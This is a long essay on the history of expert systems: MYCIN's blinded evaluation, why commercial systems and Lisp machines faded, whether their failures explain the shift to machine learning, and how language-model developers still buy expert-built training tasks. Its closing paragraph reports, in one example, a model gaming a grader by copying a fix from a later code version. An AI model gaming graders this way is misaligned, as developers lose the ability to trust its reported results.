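The Stanford group tested MYCIN twice on blood infections before its better-known test on meningitis. Specialists approved of about 75 percent of its advice both times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the group's book, explains why that figure was hard to interpret. The reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and seemed stricter with it than they would have been with a colleague. Nobody had measured how often specialists approved of each other's advice, so 75 percent could have been mediocre or close to the best achievable.

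*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third test that dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed a treatment for every case from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatments that the patients' own doctors had given as a ninth set of human prescriptions. The eight outside evaluators saw all ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a standard format, with nothing to identify MYCIN's.

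| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most evaluators | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

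The faculty averaged 55.5 percent, so MYCIN's 65 percent was more impressive than the earlier 75 percent. However, its lead over the specialists was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The ratings partly measured how cautious the evaluators were. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the evaluators wanted two drugs. Penicillin would have worked against the organisms those patients turned out to have. The patients' own doctors also covered every organism, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough.

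### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN was fully operational, and the group could have tried it in a hospital with fairly little extra effort. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, the group decided against a trial because it expected doctors to reject the system. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the research computer that ran MYCIN was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

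The group also had reasons of its own. Two of the specialists who had worked on MYCIN were leaving Stanford. Funders were reluctant to pay for extending a program that was already large and competent, and the researchers had found design faults that they preferred to address in a new program. Yu and colleagues had mentioned legal implications as an open question, but the chapter does not list legal risk among the reasons.

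Active work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, before the blinded test appeared in print. Within five years a new class of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's knowledge was badly out of date.

The builders were predicting how doctors would react, and they never tested this. They did try a remedy in their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. Before designing it, they studied how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. Doctors there already filled in a paper form at each visit, so ONCOCIN displayed the same form on a screen and worked out its advice while the doctor entered the data. A session took five to seven minutes, and doctors needed only half an hour of training. The clinic began limited use in May 1981. Convenience wasn't ONCOCIN's only advantage, since it also had written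 treatment plans to draw on, but it was built on the knowledge structures the group had developed for MYCIN.

MYCIN failed as a product even though its method had passed the test. People who say that expert systems failed may mean any of four things, each of which can happen without the others: that the method could not do the job, that products went unused, that an industry lost money, or that a label became an embarrassment.

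### How long commercial systems lasted

The best evidence on products comes from Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Gill used the telephone to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and recorded what had become of each. By 1992 companies had abandoned most or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that these systems were short-lived mainly because users didn't accept them, the company couldn't keep their developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Missing technical or economic targets was generally not the cause.

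This fits poorly with the usual story that businesses abandoned expert systems because they found them brittle or unprofitable. Some suppliers' recollections agree with Gill about the money. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert system pioneers, Denny Brown of the software company Teknowledge describes a program that checked car dealers' books for General Motors' finance company. Only two employees knew how to spot fraud or mismanagement that could lead to bankruptcy, and they couldn't keep up. Shortly before the trial version was ready, one dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. When the team ran the program on that dealer's earlier books, it detected the trouble in records from well before the bankruptcy. Brown was describing his own firm's success, but a system like that didn't need to catch many such cases to pay for itself.

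Gill's survey drew its systems from the 1987 catalogue, which limits what we can learn from it about the method. A system had to work fairly well to be listed, so the catalogue would have left out most projects that had failed technically. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, concludes that very few of the expert systems built then were ever deployed, largely because they were hard to connect to a company's other software. It would also help to know how many ordinary business programs of 1987 were still in use in 1992, since companies retire those too.

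Managerial and technical reasons are also hard to separate. Losing a developer does far more damage if nobody else understands the rules, and a difficult handover to maintenance may result as much from the way rules interact as from poor planning. Doctors were expected to refuse to use MYCIN, in large part because it ran on a slow computer with no link to the laboratory's machines, but their refusal would have counted as a lack of user acceptance.

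Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, show how mixed the reasons could be. They looked back at eight systems that they had helped develop at Nokia from 1986 onwards:

- DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, handled several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it around 1997, when the fixed-line exchange business became less important.
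- CabCon, which designed cables, never got much beyond trials. Its rules could not produce a wide enough variety of cables, and engineers found its designs clumsy to correct by hand.
- RFT, a tool for designing radio circuits, was meant to pass on experienced engineers' design rules to novices. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date proved extremely difficult. The graphical interface was still in use in 2002.
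- Nokia Planner was meant to automate project planning. Its users mostly preferred to move the tasks around themselves, and it lasted as a visual planning tool.

DXCON ended for reasons unrelated to how well its rules worked, which fits Gill's account, but CabCon failed for technical reasons. RFT and Nokia Planner survived by giving up much of the automation that had made them expert systems, so counting them in a survey as still in use would overstate how well the method had lasted.

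Nurminen and colleagues also cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them small and written by one person. The study found that success depended on the importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developers, among other factors, but found no support for the idea that it depended on management backing. "Managerial" is therefore too broad to be an explanation by itself. Gill's survey is good evidence that wrong answers and poor returns were not the main reasons for dropping systems already in use, but it is weaker evidence that the technology was not to blame, because the cost of changing rules could make a system vulnerable to any loss of staff or interest.

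Lists of successes can also mislead, because companies usually publish accounts of a system while it is new. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. If the one-third survival rate Gill found is typical, most of the 440 did not last long.

### Selling shells without knowledge

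Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group led the American market for large shells and similar tools. Feigenbaum, who co-founded the first two, had argued that knowledge was the source of an expert system's power. If so, a shell was the less valuable half of the system, and he conceded as much at the 2018 meeting when he said, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

According to Phillips, the suppliers had planned to sell software that a customer's own computing staff could set up after a little training. The tools were far too complicated for that, so the suppliers had to do much of the work themselves. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, but a consulting firm can grow only by hiring more consultants. The suppliers' venture capital backers wanted the higher profits of a product business and pressed them to sell more software, but few customers would have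 had a working system without the consulting.

Lenat, who sat on Inference's advisory board, recalled that customers usually began by switching off the advanced features of its main tool because they didn't understand them. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst describes suggesting that Teknowledge develop something more serious. The company replied that it lacked the resources, and the analyst later regretted not paying more attention to what this implied about how hard the tool was to use.

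Strong early sales had hidden the problem. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company took in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its product. Much of the early money came from the federal government, and the first corporate buyers were mostly research departments finding out what the tools could do. Many then decided that the tools were too expensive or that they could do the work in-house.

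The departments that ran companies' everyday computing were much harder to sell to. Most of the tools used Lisp, a programming language popular in AI laboratories but rare in business. Corporate data sat in systems written in other languages, so somebody had to write software to connect those systems to the tools. When Feigenbaum tried to move IntelliCorp's product out of the research group at the oil company Shell, the manager of Shell's business computers was astonished that anyone would want to put Lisp on them.

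Lisp programmers were also scarce and expensive, which raised maintenance costs. Feigenbaum put XCON's upkeep at $2.7 million a year in 1987.

Syntelligence, which sold systems for judging financial risks, supplied the knowledge along with the software, but it did not last as an independent company either. Peter Hart, one of its founders, said that after the company was sold, the knowledge it had collected never got back to universities or other firms. Inference did better by moving into customer service software and eventually went public.

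### Lisp machines

Some suppliers also depended on special hardware. Lisp programs needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s, so researchers at MIT designed a machine specifically for them. It had a graphical display, a mouse and excellent programming tools, all of which were rare at the time. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), began selling versions of it in the early 1980s. LMI sold about a dozen in its first year at $100,000 each. By 1986 the market was worth about $200 million, of which Symbolics had 58 percent and LMI 13 percent.

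A specialised computer can sell at a high price only while it stays well ahead of general-purpose ones. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, a machine that starts out four times as fast loses its lead in three years unless its maker improves it too. The makers of ordinary chips also had far larger markets to fund their research. Symbolics cut the price of its machines from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but they still cost about twice as much as comparable workstations from Sun Microsystems. Phillips considers the Symbolics machine much better for productivity, but not by enough to keep customers.

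LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. Texas Instruments, which had undercut both of them, dropped its own Lisp machine in 1991. Symbolics had made its own mistakes, including signing ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Tom Knight, one of the designers of the original MIT machine, thought the company would probably have struggled even under better managers.

None of this depended on whether rules could capture expertise, and cheaper computers made expert systems easier to sell. A survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, originally prepared for Britain's Alvey programme, supported an earlier finding that British businesses mostly used shells for personal computers and had little interest in American workstations. Nokia's NICAD, a program for designing industrial plants, started on a Symbolics machine with IntelliCorp's shell. Its developers rewrote it in C for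 ordinary workstations and later for Windows, and a spin-off company was still selling it in 2002, nine years after Symbolics went bankrupt.

### The government programmes

Public money had helped to create this market. In 1983 the American military's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan. DARPA assumed that expert systems, language understanding and machine vision would be ready for large-scale military use once computers became faster, and it planned a self-driving land vehicle as one of the main tests. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts limited what DARPA could attempt. It abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and then moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical work.

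The spending brought some returns. Brian McCune, who built systems for the military, recalled officials arguing around 1989 that a single logistics program had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. The figure deserves caution because it is a secondhand recollection of a claim made while the officials were deciding whether to keep the funding.

The suppliers suffered when DARPA cut its research funding. According to Phillips, that funding had made up a large part of the AI market, and companies that had grown through government contracts found it hard to switch to business customers.

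Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build intelligent computers by 1992, with government seed money that Feigenbaum and McCorduck put at roughly $450 million. The ten years passed without the expected breakthrough. Phillips cites later writers who blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up an unfamiliar kind of research institute, and a lack of enthusiasm among Japanese researchers. The American market was already in trouble by the time the project ended, so its disappointing end can't have caused the slump, although fear of Japan had helped inflate the boom before it.

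Britain's £350 million Alvey programme used government and industry money to fund work on knowledge-based systems, chip design, software engineering and speech. It had ended by about 1990. Phillips notes that British researchers formed fewer start-ups to sell their results than Americans did, because the business climate was less favourable.

### Why databases succeeded

Many of the founders at the 2018 meeting blamed poor management. They said they had been academics who hired the wrong chief executives, some of whom wasted money. Phillips also ranks inexperienced management and academic bias among the main causes.

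Haigh's column for Communications of the ACM makes this explanation less convincing by comparing expert systems with relational databases. A relational database stores information in linked tables, which users can search without knowing how the computer has arranged the data. Both technologies began as bold ideas that many people doubted, then led to impressive prototypes in university and industrial laboratories. Both earned Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, and were sold by start-ups with close links to universities. The database companies thrived, and the best known, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world, so academic founders and venture capital were evidently not enough to make a company fail. Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter on the expert systems market, added that suppliers of tools for personal computers and mainframes were mostly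 not academics, yet their sales faded at about the same time.

Haigh's own explanation is that most companies could not build up the skills to use expert system software. This was certainly part of it, but large business systems are hard to install too. Peter Friedland, another of the founders, pointed out that customers of companies such as SAP kept buying software even though they routinely spent several times its price on getting it to work.

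Brown thought databases benefited from a standard language, SQL, while every expert system shell was different. McCune doubted this was the cause, since standards usually follow success. He thought the more basic difference was that databases replaced systems every company already had, while expert systems did not.

His point also explains why customers would buy an empty database but not an empty shell. Companies already had customer records, accounts and stock lists to put into a database, but they usually had no rules to put into a shell until somebody got them out of their experts. The head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, had told Feigenbaum in 1987 that the message to take home was "too hard to get the knowledge".

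Harmon went further and argued that the demand had never existed. If companies had wanted expert systems, he said, they would have found another way to get them over the following 30 years. Lenat and Friedland disagreed, but both had founded companies and had an interest in believing that there was a market. Harmon's argument seems right about systems that reproduce an expert's judgement. It is less persuasive about rules in general, because suppliers eventually found customers for those.

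### Business rules

Harmon described how several of the old shell suppliers, or the companies that had bought them, spent the 1990s looking for a new use for their technology and found one in business rules. These are statements of a company's policies and procedures, such as who qualifies for a loan. Staff write them as if-then rules for an inference engine to apply. Banks and government agencies were the main customers, and Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules. Fair Isaac, best known for credit scores, eventually came to own Neuron Data, one of the later shell companies.

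The engine did much the same job as before, but the rules were far easier to get because staff copied them from manuals and regulations instead of interviewing experts about how they made decisions. Similar technology sold better once customers had the rules in writing, which supports the idea that the difficulty of getting rules from experts had held back sales of shells.

MATIAS, another system built at Nokia, analysed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. Although most of its knowledge came from existing documents on loan policy, expressing that knowledge took a few thousand rules, which were difficult to check and maintain.

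Other companies built the technique into their own products instead of buying it. In the mid-1980s, some Oracle employees attended Feigenbaum's all-day tutorial on expert systems. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided they could add the technique to their product themselves, and Feigenbaum thought they probably had gone on to do so. A technique that easy to copy can spread widely and still earn very little for the companies that introduced it.

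The survival of business rules confirms only part of what advocates had claimed. A program that applies a bank's written policy saves work and treats customers consistently, but the bank made the judgements when it wrote the policy. Harmon himself said that these programs were not exactly expert systems.

### The AI winter

The name fell out of favor much more than the technique did. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, and people in the field were already using the phrase at a conference in 1984. Many histories describe a first winter in the 1970s, but Haigh argues that it never happened, because the research community grew steadily through that decade. In Haigh's view, the only real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about twenty years.

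His evidence includes Google's counts of phrases in a large collection of English texts. "Expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s. Use of both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s, with "expert systems" falling faster. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling. AI work also received no Turing Awards between 1995 and 2010.

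Word counts measure what people write about, which can change much faster than what they do. Banks that ran business rules had no reason to call them artificial intelligence, and had good reason to avoid the phrase once it became associated with failed companies. People in the industry told Phillips that a program stopped being called AI as soon as it worked.

Haigh acknowledges that the counts probably understate how well AI held up in universities. In 1991, as the market shrank, the main American computing societies included AI and robotics among the ten subject areas every computer science student should cover. In South Korea, publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Research on neural networks also continued, mostly under other names, such as pattern recognition and machine learning.

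## Whether these failures explain the shift to machine learning

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. By the 2010s it had taken over most of AI, and people often explain this by saying that expert systems failed and the field moved on. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives this explanation. Expert systems proved brittle, hard to adapt, and expensive to build and maintain. The boom ended, and researchers began to hope that programs could learn the knowledge that people had been coding by hand.

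If these failures explain the shift, machine learning should have gained ground soon after the market for expert systems shrank around 1990. Many of its developers should have built expert systems earlier and given the failures of rules as their reason for changing. One kind of machine learning fits some of these predictions quite well, but most of the methods that led to today's AI don't.

### Rules learned from examples

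Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, explained why he had taken up rule induction, which derives rules from recorded cases. After nearly ten years of knowledge engineering, he thought no more than ten systems were earning money, and he blamed the use of interviews to get rules from experts. Tests in his Edinburgh laboratory, for which he gave no figures, had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. Experts train apprentices mainly with well-chosen examples, so he wanted programs to learn that way too.

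The main program for this was ID3, which Ross Quinlan began in 1978 while visiting Stanford, where he tried a programming exercise that Michie had set for a class. He extended a 1960s algorithm by Earl Hunt, a psychologist he had once assisted.

ID3 turns a table of cases into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. It picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If a fraction p of the cases in a group have one outcome and the rest have another, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 when the cases split evenly and 0 when they all have the same outcome.

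In an invented example, four of eight borrowers repaid their loans, so the uncertainty starts at 1. One possible question is whether the borrower owns a home. Three of the four owners repaid, as did one of the four renters. Each group has an uncertainty of 0.81, so this question removes 0.19. Another is whether the borrower has been in the same job for two years. All three borrowers with two years in the same job repaid, as did one of the other five. The uncertainties are 0 and 0.72, which average 0.45 when weighted by group size, so this question removes 0.55. ID3 therefore uses the job question first, then repeats the process on the group of five.

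*Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) reports that American Express used a tree of this kind in Britain. The company's loan officers were no more than 50 percent accurate at predicting which borderline applicants would default. Michie and his colleagues built the tree from 1,014 past cases in under a week, and it was right about 70 percent of the time.

The people and motives fit the common story that the failures of expert systems led to machine learning. Michie had been close to expert systems from the start, and he turned to induction because eliciting knowledge from experts was so slow. But the timing doesn't fit, because he and Quinlan were working on induction before most companies had heard of expert systems. They also wanted to use it to build expert systems faster, with rules that an expert could still read and correct.

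The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which ran one of the field's main conferences, evidently saw learning the same way. According to Senator, "knowledge acquisition" first appeared as a category at the conference in 1986, with four papers, and the conference grouped it with machine learning in 1987. Senator cautiously suggests that the organisers had recognised that collecting knowledge by hand was not enough.

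Companies were slower to take an interest. In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) quoted Buchanan's 1989 remark that the commercial world of expert systems "seems unconvinced that machine learning has anything to offer yet", and they thought it was still largely true several years later. If businesses had dropped rules in order to adopt machine learning, they should have done so in the early 1990s.

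### The soybean study

The best-known comparison of rules taken from experts with rules learned from examples is Michalski and Chilausky's *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980). At the University of Illinois, they prepared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases, one from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis and the other by running a program on cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the notes to a public copy of the data donated by Ming Tan and Jeff Schlimmer, gives 290 training cases and 340 test cases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, reports that the learned rules put the right disease first in 97.6 percent of the test cases, compared with 71.8 percent for the experts' rules.

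The experts' rules separated essential signs from confirming ones and gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A plant with abnormal leaves and mildew on their upper surface in August shows every essential sign of powdery mildew. If the temperature is normal but the weather hasn't been dry, the plant meets only one of the two confirming conditions, so the rule scores it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The learned rules were simpler lists of conditions. One set of conditions for purple seed stain, for example, was normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size.

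Much of the gap came from how the two sets of rules ranked close alternatives. When a diagnosis counted as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere on the program's list, the experts' rules scored 96.9 percent and the learned rules 100, though the lists averaged nearly three diseases. Michie, citing a 1976 report on the same project, gives different figures. He reports 307 training cases and 376 test cases, with accuracies of more than 99 percent for the learned rules and 83 percent for the rules of the pathologist, Barry Jacobsen. The figure of 307 matches the public data when four rare diseases are included. Jacobsen then improved his rules until they reached 93 percent, and later adopted the machine's rules as his own reference. The advantage of learning therefore ranged from about 3 to 26 percentage points, depending on the version of the rules and the scoring.

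Ben-David and Mandel point out that the learning program in the study already contained knowledge taken from experts. Pathologists had also supplied the correct answers it learned from, so the study did not compare data with expertise.

The data had problems too. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) forwarded a note from Marion Edwards, a British researcher who had found that the public copy of the data differed from the original. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The ten cases in the public copy supported the learned rule, but 17 cases in another file from Michalski's group supported the experts' rule. Edwards could not establish which was right. If the original sample was wrong, the program had learned a wrong rule from it, and test cases with the same error would have made that rule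 look accurate.

In a small experiment by Ben-David and Mandel, business students graded 100 imaginary lecturers on four qualities, then wrote rules to reproduce their own grades. Grading took most of them less than 20 minutes, and writing the rules took more than an hour. The rules had an average squared error of 1.27 on grades held back for testing, compared with 0.32 for neural networks and 0.55 for another learning program. Linear regression had an error of 0.53, so much of the benefit came from fitting a formula to people's decisions instead of relying on their explanations. Only 14 students finished, none was an expert, and they had no chance to improve their rules as a knowledge engineer would have. Even so, the result agrees with Michie's view that people can make judgements more reliably than they can describe them.

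Ben-David and Frank note in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* that relatively few publications compare the two approaches on the same problem, as the famous soybean study did.

### Methods that began elsewhere

Rule induction was a fairly small part of what became machine learning. *Between the Booms*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, traces three larger developments to people with other aims.

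| Method | Early work | Where it came from | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule induction | 1960s and 1970s | Psychology, then AI researchers avoiding interviews | Some industrial use from the mid-1980s |
| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s | IBM, which wanted new uses for its mainframes | About 1992 in language research |
| Probabilistic networks | Mid-1980s | Judea Pearl's work on uncertain knowledge | 1990s |
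| Neural networks trained by backpropagation | 1980s | Psychology, cognitive science and engineering | About 2012 |

IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because minicomputers were threatening its mainframe business. Fred Jelinek's group there calculated from a large body of text how often one word follows another, and combined this with how well each word matched the sound. It didn't try to make the machine understand language. "For" and "four" sound the same, so the program can't tell them apart by sound alone. If "for" follows "waiting" 300 times as often as "four" does, the program chooses "for". The group's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges.

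Jelinek joked that his speech recognition system improved every time he fired a linguist, so his group at IBM was turning away from hand-written knowledge. But it did so before the expert systems industry existed, and IBM didn't think of the work as AI. The difficulty of writing knowledge down seems to have affected speech recognition and expert systems separately. In 2000, Gaines described speech recognition as a routine office product with no significant connection to developments in AI.

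Pearl, a specialist in search methods at the University of California, Los Angeles, was closer to expert systems. His networks replaced improvised measures such as MYCIN's certainty factors with proper probabilities. For Heckerman's burglar alarm, a network has arrows from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and stores the chance of an alarm for each of the four combinations. If the alarm sounds and the radio reports an earthquake, the calculated chance of a burglary falls without anyone having to write a rule for that situation. This directly addressed one fault of rule-based programs, but Pearl developed the method in the mid-1980s, at the height of the boom. He also expected human experts to define the relationships, so the networks improved how programs reasoned but still required people to obtain knowledge from experts.

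Research on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, began long before expert systems collapsed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. More layers removed the limit, but researchers then needed a way to adjust the connections in the middle. Backpropagation does this by comparing the network's output with the right answer, working backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and changing each one slightly to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method well known in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI. Attendance at AI conferences also peaked in 1986 because of enthusiasm for expert systems, so their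 collapse can't have prompted the work.

### The long wait for neural networks

Backpropagation needed large amounts of data and computing power. Its first prominent success was reading handwritten digits at Bell Labs, and the technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, but neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to sort images into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the win to the network's many layers and to graphics chips, which the video game industry had made cheap and powerful. The images came from the web. The following year, almost every entrant used neural networks.

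The runner-up to AlexNet also used machine learning, applied to image features that people had designed. None of the programs AlexNet beat were expert systems, and hand-written rules had long been uncompetitive in image recognition by then. The failure of expert systems around 1990 is a poor explanation for a change about twenty years later, especially when the lack of data and hardware explains the delay so well.

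The collapse probably did matter indirectly. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, according to Communications of the ACM, and in 1995 the textbook that became standard gave them a chapter. Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones. However, the slump also made grants for AI research harder to get, which can't have helped anyone working on learning under the AI label. Case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a similar past case and adapts its solution, benefited most in the short run. Senator recalls that it dominated the 1990 AAAI conference.

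### What learning did about each failure

Machine learning did most to reduce the work of eliciting rules from experts. British Petroleum used rule induction to build a program for designing vessels that separate gas from oil, and got about 2,500 rules from 1,600 examples. At Michie's estimate of two rules a week, collecting that many by interview would have taken about 24 years. A learned rule may be worth less than one an expert has thought about, but induction still saved a great deal of time.

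Experts still had plenty to do, however. Michie conceded that only they could say which attributes of a case to record. Astronomers labelled sky objects for a program meant to classify a huge photographic survey, but its first results were poor. It reached 94 percent accuracy only after they helped devise better measurements. A program at an American printing plant needed examples of normal running as much as of faults, but technicians didn't want to spend time recording data from a machine that was working well.

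Later neural networks could find useful features in raw pixels, so people no longer had to specify attributes, but they still had to label the images for the 2012 contest. Language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, reduced this work further by learning mainly from existing writing. The difficulty of eliciting knowledge from experts was therefore a cause of the early interest in rule induction, and avoiding it remains an attraction of learning in general. This difficulty can't explain why neural networks succeeded when they did, because it was just as well known in 1985.

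Brittleness is much harder to connect with the shift to machine learning. A program that has learned to diagnose 15 diseases from examples is no better prepared for a sixteenth than one whose rules came from a pathologist. The soybean test didn't measure this, because its training and test cases covered the same 15 diseases. Learning does make it easier to cover more situations if someone can collect examples of them, but the program is still brittle outside that wider range. Early machine learning therefore didn't solve the problem, though the damage brittleness did to the reputation of expert systems may have encouraged people to look elsewhere.

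Machine learning had mixed results with maintenance. A steelworks at Jesenice in Slovenia used a learned decision tree to monitor the mixture of oil and water that cooled its rolling mill. When the works changed the mixture and its supplier, the tree stopped performing well, and staff could not correct it by hand. They collected new decisions from the expert and ran the learning program again, but this worked only after they and the expert had chosen new attributes. Retraining spared them from tracing interactions between rules, the difficulty that had plagued XCON's maintainers, but they still had to notice the problem, find the expert and gather new data.

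Retraining would have helped DEC less, because a new computer has no past orders to use as training data. The engineers who designed it already know which parts fit together, so in such cases writing the rule is quicker than waiting for examples. This is one reason rules survived in product configuration and business policy. Maintenance costs therefore gave companies a reason to want machine learning for some jobs, but those costs had little to do with the research that produced it.

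Learning also did not solve the organisational problems that ended many working systems. Langley and Simon report that few learned programs for medical diagnosis went into use, despite repeated demonstrations that they could be more accurate than physicians. Doctors had been just as reluctant to use programs with hand-written rules. A program that learned to fill in office forms saved up to 87 percent of keystrokes in tests, and one university department used it for eight months until a change of hardware ended the project.

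### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton offered a broader explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but that progress eventually levels off. General methods that can use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, then overtake the hand-built ones as computing gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

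Sutton's argument explains the timing better than the common story does. In 1984, IBM's speech recogniser needed a mainframe running overnight to process one sentence. Four years earlier, R1 was already configuring computer orders in two and a half minutes. That evidence gave people good reason to write rules, which is compatible with Sutton's argument because his claim is about what happens later. But he selected successes as his examples, and he gives no way to predict when computing power will be enough. His essay is an interpretation of the history, and nobody has tested it as a law.

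Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He did not favour expert systems, and had argued for years that robots should learn to cope by interacting with the world. But he objected that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity, applied in different places. Image-recognition networks such as AlexNet work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also had to assemble and label the data. Brooks added that training needs far more examples than a child does, that the computing uses a great deal of energy, and that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. He wanted any comparison to take all of this into account.

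Brooks and Sutton disagree less about the history than they seem to. Designers can build in an assumption about where objects appear in pictures once, and it helps with every image, whereas an expert system needed new rules for each disease or component. Designers can therefore still contribute a lot of knowledge without supplying it case by case. This is a good argument against the view that learning needs no human knowledge, but it does not refute Sutton's main point about computing power.

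Many people have since cited the essay in support of building ever larger language models, though Sutton is less sure that they fit its argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that such models do exploit enormous computing power but also depend on putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, because human-written text, unlike experience, will run out. The two kinds of system are less distinct than this suggests, since developers had already begun to train language models further by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check.

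Sutton is right that the text is human knowledge. But developers no longer had to interview the people who had that knowledge, because those people had already written it down for each other, much as DEC's manuals had given McDermott a start on R1. A program could now use the text without anyone turning it into rules.

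## Whether today's models share the same weaknesses

All three problems that troubled expert systems persist in some form in language models, though the causes are different. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but the companies developing them still spend heavily on human experts. The models can also fail without warning, and their knowledge goes out of date.

### What developers still buy from experts

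Learning to predict text gives a model wide knowledge but doesn't reliably make it good at a particular job, such as reviewing a contract. Developers try to improve its performance by training it further on material that specialists prepare for the purpose.

*Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, follows a worker it calls Katya at Mercor, an American supplier of training data whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each question took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. AI developers pay for such criteria because a computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can check a program, by running it.

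Specialists also build practice tasks, each with an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task that uses a replica of a Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. The model has to find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and the grader checks its figures against the correct ones. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so several interviewees wanted tasks that it solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

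The interviewees worried most about graders that a model can satisfy without doing the work. For example, a model asked to repair a program might find the repair in a later version of the code. Builders have to repeatedly run the task, look for such tricks and correct the grader. McDermott went through much the same cycle with R1's rules.

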